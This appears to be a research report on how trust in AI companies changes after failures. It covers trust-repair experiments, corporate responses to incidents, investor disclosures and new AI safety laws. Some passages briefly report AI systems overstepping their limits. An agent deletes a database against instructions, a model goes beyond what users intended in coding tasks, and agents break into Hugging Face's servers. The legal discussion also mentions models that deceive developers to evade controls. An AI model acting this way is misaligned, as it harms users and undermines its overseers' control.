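Habit seems to matter more than distrust in the market as a whole. Morning Consult's 2026 briefing *Our Best Intel* reports that the share of people who cited being happy with their current AI as a reason not to try another rose by 4.3 points to about 29 percent, while the share who cited distrust of AI stayed flat at about 26 percent. Meanwhile, users' emotional connection to the leading chatbots weakened, falling from 4.06 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale for ChatGPT and from 3.80 to 3.35 for Gemini.

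Researchers have paid less attention to whether trust returns because people forget the failure. A pollster could test this by reminding a random half of respondents about an old failure and then asking everyone how much they trust the company. If trust had returned because people forgot, the reminder should bring back much of the distrust. Regular users should react less to the reminder if trust had returned because the product improved. Asking people what they remember before reminding them would also show how many had ever heard of the failure.

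### When the mistake comes last

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) shows how later good performance can repair trust. In the experiment, 364 people watched an AI system classify 14 images. Some played military operators looking for security threats, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

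Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake in the same place. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower when the system ended on a severe mistake than when it made no mistakes. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." People who saw a mistake on the first image often came to trust the system as it got the rest right, although some in the military role stayed wary.

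The effects were modest. Severity, timing and their combination each had a partial eta squared of 0.04, meaning each explained about 4 percent of the variation in trust that the other factors did not. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistake, the combination was no longer statistically significant, though severity and timing still were. The social media setting produced no significant differences between particular conditions, but with only about 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

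Participants who saw the mistake last also rated the system before they could see it do better. Their low trust might have faded after ten more correct images. People who read about a chatbot's failure but never use it are in a similar position, since the failure may be the last thing they learn about the product. Daily users see hundreds of ordinary answers afterwards. If the experiment's results carry over to chatbots, distrust should last longer among non-users, but few polls follow the two groups separately after a failure.

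### What an apology can repair

Most experiments on trust repair use robots. A robot makes a mistake while working with a person, then apologises, explains, denies responsibility or promises to do better, and the person rates their trust in it again. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the results for all four responses as mixed. In one experiment with repeated failures, none of them fully restored trust, though the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover.

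Denying a failure seems to be a poor choice for a robot. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. Between people, the better response depends on the kind of failure. Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that apologies repaired trust better after a competence failure, while denials worked better after an integrity failure, because an apology for dishonesty confirms it. But denials had this advantage only when later evidence pointed to innocence, and apologies worked better when it pointed to guilt.

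That makes denial risky for an AI company. If it insists that it never meant its chatbot to behave that way, former employees or internal documents, such as Meta's rules on chats with children, may later contradict it.

Blaming an outside cause can also help restore trust, at least in a laboratory. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation task in which people's trust recovered best when the robot attributed its mistake to outside causes, and worst when it attributed it to a lack of integrity. This seems to conflict with the evidence that accepting blame helps. One difference is that an outside cause, such as a blocked sensor, may be real and unlikely to recur, while a flat denial gives people no reason to expect better next time. Participants also had no way to check the robot's excuse, whereas journalists can check a company's claim that its users or a rogue employee were at fault.

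Studies reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that specific explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements, and that explanations worked even better with an apology. Willison's reactions to OpenAI's two posts about GPT-4o's flattery fit this finding, since only the detailed post satisfied him.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot apologies that were bare, empathic or explained the error. Participants judged pairs of apologies for a factual error, an invented claim and a biased answer. They generally preferred the explanation, but no single kind of apology suited every error. The experiment measured which apology people liked better, so it does not show how much trust an apology would restore after a real failure.

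Promises to improve are risky because the next failure can break them. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment in which trust fell further when a robot failed again after promising to improve than when it failed again after offering no response. xAI took this risk in May 2025, when it promised new checks on Grok's instructions less than two months before Grok praised Hitler. Apologies and explanations also become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, according to *WSM-Aware HRI*.

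Robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than robots that waited for approval. This finding may not carry over to AI agents, because a user whose agent has just deleted a database against instructions would probably not want it to start repairs without asking.

The robot experiments are also a limited guide to companies because the participants lose very little. A robot that hands someone the wrong part delays them by a few seconds, and they usually have no reason to suspect a financial motive. Few Americans start with much trust in AI companies. In the survey that Laughlin reports, only 12 percent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13 percent that the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm.

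In a survey reported in Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, 44 percent of respondents said safety guardrails would increase their trust in AI, 41 percent chose more control for users, and 40 percent chose better accuracy. Only 13 percent chose an endorsement from a brand they trusted. The most popular answers were all changes to the product, though people are not always good at predicting what will change their minds.

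## How companies responded

People told Morning Consult that changes to AI products would increase their trust the most, but companies usually respond to a failure with a public statement. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024. It found a public statement from the responsible party in 51 percent of them, a change to the system's design in 11 percent, compensation in 6 percent, and the long-term or permanent withdrawal of a product or feature in 4 percent.

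A language model did most of the sorting, and in a check it agreed with human coders on 87 percent of decisions about responses. Errors matter most for rare responses such as withdrawals. If the model wrongly reported a withdrawal in 2 percent of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 47 withdrawals it found would be false. Such errors are unlikely to explain why statements were so much more common than design changes. News coverage could explain part of the difference, because a company can fix its software without telling anyone.

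### From denial to lasting change

Companies have responded to AI failures in at least seven ways:

| Response | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the claim that it caused harm | OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death |
| Blaming others | Points to users, a supplier or an employee | X warns users who prompt Grok to make illegal images |
| Apology | Accepts fault and expresses regret | Microsoft apologises for Tay |
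| Technical explanation | Describes the fault behind the failure | OpenAI traces GPT-4o's flattery to its reward signals |
| Withdrawal or restriction | Removes a product or limits its use | Google pauses Gemini's images of people |
| Compensation | Pays or refunds the people affected | Replit offers Jason Lemkin a refund |
| Lasting change | Tests, designs or governs later products differently | Replit separates test databases from live ones |

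Companies often combine several of these responses. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which was against the airline's policy. The airline admitted that the chatbot had misled him and said it would update the chatbot, but refused him a refund. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Popchanovska and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

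### Coombs's theory of crisis communication

The communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs sorts an organisation's responses to a crisis into three groups. It can deny, by rejecting any link to the crisis, attacking its accusers or blaming a scapegoat. It can diminish, by arguing that the harm was small or that it had little control over events. Or it can rebuild, by apologising or compensating the victims. His situational crisis communication theory predicts that the response that best protects an organisation's reputation depends on how responsible people think it is for the crisis.

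A company can deny a false rumour, and an excuse may be enough after a technical fault that nobody could have foreseen. Preventable human error or deliberate misconduct calls for an apology or compensation. People hold a company more responsible for a crisis if it has had others before, so a company with a bad record may need to apologise for an accident that another company could just explain. Coombs calls this the "Velcro effect" in slides from the Institute for Public Relations (2013).

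Apologising for everything can be expensive. In experiments, a full apology after an accident protected an organisation's reputation no better than an excuse did, as long as the organisation also showed concern for victims and explained how it would prevent a repeat. An excessive response can even make people suspect that the crisis is worse than they had thought. Coombs argues that an organisation should warn people of danger and help those it has harmed before it tries to protect its reputation.

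By this theory, xAI was less able to rely on excuses after each of Grok's failures. Its apology in July 2025 fits Coombs's advice for a company that had already blamed a rogue employee twice that year. The theory would also predict that X gained little in January 2026 by blaming its users for Grok's sexualised images. A study by Coombs and others, described in Emerald Publishing's *Crisis communication*, found that denying responsibility usually does an organisation more damage, especially when the organisation is at fault.

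AI failures are hard to place in this scheme because people can disagree about whether the error was technical or human, as they could over GPT-4o's flattery. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and saw companies starting to take advantage of this uncertainty about who is accountable.

*When Algorithms Fail (2021)* proposes that consumers react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. But Longoni and colleagues found that people are more likely to expect other algorithms to repeat one algorithm's failure than to expect other people to repeat one person's. A company that blames its AI might therefore protect its own brand but make people warier of other companies' AI.

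### Few official accounts

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted it to work like aviation's accident records, which help the whole industry learn from each crash. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the company involved, because they hope these responses will include details that news stories lack.

Richards and colleagues examined the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 reports as of March 2025. Only 48 incidents had reports tagged as responses, 163 in total. Just five of those reports were official statements that the company had made on its own initiative, and even these lacked enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. (One passage of the study gives the total as 64, but only 163 fits its finding that 97 percent of tagged reports fell short of the database's definition of a response.)

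The other tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. In many of those comments, the company blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that a supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. When a hospital found that a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor it.

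Companies often comment on a failure but rarely acknowledge it directly without prompting. Xiao and colleagues found statements in half of their incidents, which seems to contradict the AI Incident Database, but the two mainly differ in definition. Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement, including denials and self-justification, while the database counts only direct, unprompted acknowledgments of the incident.

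Richards and colleagues also concluded that being able to identify the company responsible does not bring more accountability. The same organisation had built and deployed the system, leaving no doubt about who was responsible, in 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system, most of them deepfakes, made up 9 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with a response.

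The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. An unknown developer cannot issue a statement, so the responses to anonymous deepfakes came from other people. In a case of fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school, the 21 tagged reports described the actions of parents, the school, police and politicians. The comparison therefore shows which incidents provoked a public reaction, not which companies accepted responsibility. The numbers are also small. A proportional share for known companies would have been about 22 of the 48 incidents instead of 16, a difference that chance could explain.

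A few cases suggest that the law matters more than whether people can identify the company. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, one company had both built and deployed the system that harmed users. Authorities held the company to account in three of these under existing laws, such as those on trading and personal data. In the other four, most companies did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature.

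### Announcements in 9,705 news articles

Popchanovska and colleagues looked more broadly, at 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, including 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. They used one news article for each entry and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list any reported actions taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. The model then gave each remaining entry up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. A technical fault removed nine entries, leaving 6,893 classified.

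To check the model's labels, two people independently classified 300 of the entries. The labels they agreed on made up 66 percent of all the labels either used. The model agreed more closely with each of them, at 76 and 81 percent, so its choices were about as consistent as a person's. But the model and both people had only the category names, not the definitions, so they could have agreed on a label and still misapplied it.

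The two most common labels were investigating an incident, which covered about a third of the classified entries, and reporting one, which covered slightly fewer. Regulators, courts and police, rather than companies, took many of the actions in the data. Only 288 entries, or about 4 percent, were labeled as denial.

That figure probably understates how often companies avoid responsibility. Journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent or delays, and Popchanovska and colleagues intended to count a company's defence in court as part of the lawsuit, not as a denial. The label was also applied in some odd cases, including one where an executive had answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you".

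Using one article for each entry probably favours early responses too. For the AI Incident Database, Popchanovska and colleagues used the first report linked to each incident. A company can announce an investigation within hours, but settling a lawsuit or changing how it tests its products may take years, so neither would appear in an article from the first week.

The labels record the responses that companies and authorities announced after an incident. If a company told a journalist that it would retrain its chatbot, the entry received a label whether or not the company did so. Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any response was carried out, reduced harm or prevented another failure.

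### What companies tell investors

Companies have a stronger reason to be accurate when they write to investors. In the United States, those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI incidents appear in these disclosures.

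Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. For the 1,901 incidents where the company had made filings both before and after the event, the researchers could see whether it had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

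For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after. The omissions followed a clear pattern:

- Companies disclosed the risk behind 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers, security holes and crashes involving driver assistance.
- They disclosed fewer than half of the risks behind discrimination and privacy incidents.
- They disclosed only 2 percent of the risks behind harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power.

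In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the changes.

The likely reason is that the rules protect investors. Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue, and a lawsuit costs shareholders money. It is much harder for any one person to sue over false news that spreads across a whole country. But Allmendinger and colleagues did not measure what the incidents cost the companies, so they cannot rule out that some companies left out risks investors should have known about.

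Companies have started to disclose more. The share of incidents whose risk they never mentioned fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, though they still almost never mentioned harms to society. The incidents themselves seem to have prompted little of this change. Companies added the missing type of risk after only 99 of the 1,901 incidents, and revised an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved after just 23. They reported the incident themselves in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

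Even these figures may overstate disclosure, because the study counted a general warning that AI can be inaccurate as disclosure of any false answer. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so its findings don't cover some of the best-known failures. OpenAI accounts for more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### Did any response change later practice?

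A company's response counts as a change in practice if it is new, lasts and probably would not have happened without the failure. The last condition is the hardest to establish because lawsuits and inquiries often follow a scandal. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues note that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

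The best-documented change is in how OpenAI tests models before release. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the company said it was adding tests for sycophancy to the checks a model must go through before launch. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

Later documents show that OpenAI expanded its testing, at least for related dangers. In October 2025 it committed to testing all future models for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and for mental health emergencies such as psychosis or mania. The following month, OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-5.1 safety report that these tests had become part of its pre-release review. Its report on the models it released in August 2026 still lists mental health among the safety evaluations.

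OpenAI introduced the new tests alongside a change to the product. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and made responses that fell short of its standards 65 to 80 percent less common. OpenAI set those standards and measured the reduction itself. If the figure is right, 20 to 35 percent of such responses would still occur.

The flattery failure was probably one cause of this work, but not the only one. In May 2025, more than three months before Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI had already written that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this would become a bigger part of its safety work. But it made its firm commitment on mental health only after the lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which gave it other strong reasons to act.

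Companies can also run a test without acting on its result. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 that bad behaviour could block a launch. In its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, but the company released it anyway. It may have judged the problem too small to justify a delay. Publishing the result made OpenAI more open, but it doesn't show that the new tests can stop a release.

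Publishing system prompts has a weaker record. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's, and that did not prevent its failure that July. Publication may still deter an employee from secretly editing the main prompt, but readers can't tell from the prompt how the model will respond.

Age checks changed the products more visibly. Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta had different failures, but all three restricted young users between November 2025 and January 2026. This suggests that they were responding more to shared legal and political pressure than to lessons from their own products. It is too early to know how well the checks work, and teenagers have a reason to evade them.

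Google's ban on labelling gorillas was still in place after eight years, but it avoided the original problem instead of solving it. Lessons from one product's failure also did not always carry over to other products. Sydney, which ran on an OpenAI model, gave developers a clear reason in 2023 to test long conversations thoroughly, but ChatGPT's safeguards could still weaken during long conversations two and a half years later.

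### Release first, correct later

Xiao and colleagues argue that corporate statements often serve to protect reputations, and found that AI companies issued them more than four times as often as they changed a system's design. Richards and colleagues accuse Microsoft of using its apology for Tay to win acceptance for further public experiments. Microsoft's Peter Lee had called Twitter "the logical place for us to engage with a massive group of users". Richards and colleagues accept that developers can learn from a broader group of users, but object that a massive group is not the obvious next step.

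Companies reply that no test can reproduce everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that its "evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems and learn what matters to users. On this view, companies make a product safer by releasing it and correcting it quickly, and a public correction is a sign that the process works.

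The companies are right, up to a point, that testing can miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. After release, if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, about 5,000 of them will get a dangerous answer that week.

But this argument excuses only failures that testing was unlikely to find. OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release. xAI could have known before releasing its product that some users would request sexualised images of real people.

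A company can also learn from real use without exposing everyone at once. In the same example, a trial in which 100,000 volunteers each held ten conversations would produce about ten dangerous answers, giving the company a good chance of noticing the problem. Microsoft admitted users to the new Bing gradually, and the early users found Sydney within days. But volunteers for such trials tend to be adults who enjoy new technology. Teenagers and people in a mental health crisis are less likely to sign up, so a trial could miss the failures most dangerous to them.

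## From voluntary promises to legal duties

A company that releases a product and corrects it later asks the authorities to trust that it will notice its mistakes and report them honestly. In 2023, regulators in Italy and California each withdrew that trust from one AI company under existing laws. California, New York and the European Union have since created general duties for AI developers, including those that have had no public failure.

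### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an urgent order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data.

The Garante objected to ChatGPT's routine operation as well as the leak. In a statement reprinted in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), it said that OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT got facts about people wrong. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, or it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

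Altman replied that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and the company stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video two days later, and then offered changes in writing. The Garante cited this willingness when it set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

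OpenAI had to meet seven of the conditions by 30 April. Among other things, it had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false information about themselves, and ask users their age. The other two conditions were a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. The service could return before the investigation ended, according to the Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023).

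ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the announcement. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI had also extended some of the new information to users outside Italy. The changes gave people more information and control but did not make the model more accurate, and a child could pass the age check by lying.

In November 2024 the Garante concluded that OpenAI had broken the law, and in December it announced a €15 million fine. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists further charges, including that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 leak and had not run the publicity campaign. If OpenAI did not run the campaign, it kept its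 access to Italy for more than a year with one of the nine conditions unmet. Mondaq's *Data privacy violation* reports that the Garante still took the company's cooperation into account when it set the fine.

*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later because the wrong regulator had imposed it. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The judges did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the annulment is not evidence that the Garante was wrong to distrust the company.

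### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging. Cruise met several authorities that day, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Cruise and the DMV disagree about what happened at their meeting. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video the department saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise published a law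 firm's finding that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video. The firm said internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly.

Both accounts agree that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm found that Cruise had expected the video to "speak for itself" and officials to ask questions. Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the firm's report, writes that this happened at one meeting that afternoon, where the city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without technical trouble and asked about the dragging. This supports Cruise's claim that it did not plan to hide the footage from officials. But at 6:45 that morning, two Cruise executives had decided not to correct the company's public statement or give journalists the full video.

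On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to carry passengers in them. It ruled that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) notes that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The order did not affect Cruise's rival Waymo, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, so the DMV had lost trust in Cruise rather than in driverless cars as a whole.

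The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the meetings. But Cruise had hired the firm, which interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Cruise's written report to the federal vehicle safety agency is harder to excuse. The form required a description of events after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. It did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash, although it had sent the agency the full video on the first day. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

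A month later, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not mention the suspension, but it probably made competing harder, because Waymo kept operating in San Francisco while Cruise could not.

### The failure or the company's candour?

In California the failure alone could have justified the suspension, because a car that moves off with a person underneath it is dangerous whether or not its maker reports it promptly. But the DMV depends on companies for much of its evidence about their cars. Once it believed that Cruise had withheld the most important fact about a crash, it had less reason to believe Cruise's claim that a software update had fixed the fault. The law firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", suggesting that candour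 would have prevented it. Nobody can confirm this, because the DMV cited both the danger and the withheld information without ranking them.

In Italy, OpenAI's cooperation seems to have determined how quickly ChatGPT returned, but it did not settle whether the company had broken the law. What happened to the fine depended on where OpenAI had its European office, not on the failure or the company's candour.

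The contrast between the two companies is only weak evidence that regulators punish concealment more than failure, because the cases also differed in other ways. Cruise's car had seriously injured someone, while the Italian case concerned personal data. The Garante could also write its conditions as a list of changes to a website, whereas the DMV would have needed proof that a car would behave safely in a crash nobody had foreseen.

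### Promises to the White House

Neither regulator had a law written for AI developers in general. The first attempt at common rules in the United States was voluntary. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models before release, including with outside experts. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and publish the capabilities and limitations of major new models.

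The commitments relied almost entirely on trust. They set no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for breaking a promise, and each company could largely decide how much testing was enough. A consumer agency might still have pursued a company that deceived the public about whether it had kept its commitments.

That October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that legally required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

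### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers of "frontier models", defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular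 summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general enforces the law, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains, and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

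SB 53 reduces the trust placed in companies but leaves much of it in place. A developer still writes its own safety plan and assesses its own models, but it can now face a penalty for ignoring the plan or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Under a rule like that, an omission such as Cruise's could be a violation even if the accident itself was not. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information that the company does not control.

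Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so officials may learn things about a company that the public does not.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite much of it. The original bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version drops that ban and cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

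Much of the new text follows SB 53, but the deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter, at 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

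A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice specifies what "undue delay" means. Companies that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

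For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins are an early use of these powers. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

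| Rules | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Capabilities and limitations of major new models | The public | None for incidents | None |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
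| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents | A new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's for a big company. The Commission could fine a developer that earns $20 billion a year up to $600 million, while California could seek $1 million for a single violation.

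### A break-in that SB 53 did not cover

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, but the law did not cover the incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Entering another company's servers does not by itself meet the definition.

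State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower SB 53 was a mistake.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over the summer's incidents. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the agencies had to consider mandatory outside checks, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. California published its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

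The order is a clearer sign of falling regulatory trust than SB 53, because the same governor moved from accepting companies' own assessments to considering independent proof. But the order called only for recommendations and did not yet impose these duties on developers.

### Did falling trust produce these laws?

SB 53 offers some support for the view that the move from voluntary promises to legal duties reflects a loss of trust after a series of failures. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This shows distrust of voluntary reporting, though the legislature did not tie it to any particular failure.

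Growing capability explains the content of these laws better than past product failures do. SB 53, like Biden's order, selects models by the computing power used to train them, a rough measure of capability, and takes no account of a company's record. California's legislature also cited "advances in AI model capabilities" and the possibility of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident excludes Grok's sexualised images, Google's false answers and, most likely, the deaths that families blame on chatbots. The law would probably cover these well-known failures if lawmakers had written it in response to them. The EU's broader definition could include a death that a chatbot indirectly led to.

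Lawmakers had also planned most of these rules before the failures that seem to have prompted them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models later, but the final Act became law in 2024, with enforcement set to start in August 2026. Enforcement began so soon after the Hugging Face break-in by coincidence.

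The timing of SB 53 involved a similar coincidence. Senator Scott Wiener announced the bill's main transparency duties on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* traces the duties to a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom, which had recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in a report published in June.

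Governments also compete to write the rules that others copy. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes California and New York as rivals in a race, and reports that California dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Hochul then moved New York's law closer to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Competition can explain why similar laws appeared within months of each other, but it doesn't explain why the states wanted them.

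### Moves in the other direction

Some governments loosened their AI rules while visible failures continued, which suggests that such failures do not steadily reduce regulatory trust. Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty three months after the Garcia lawsuit, and the change of president explains the repeal better than any change in how AI behaved.

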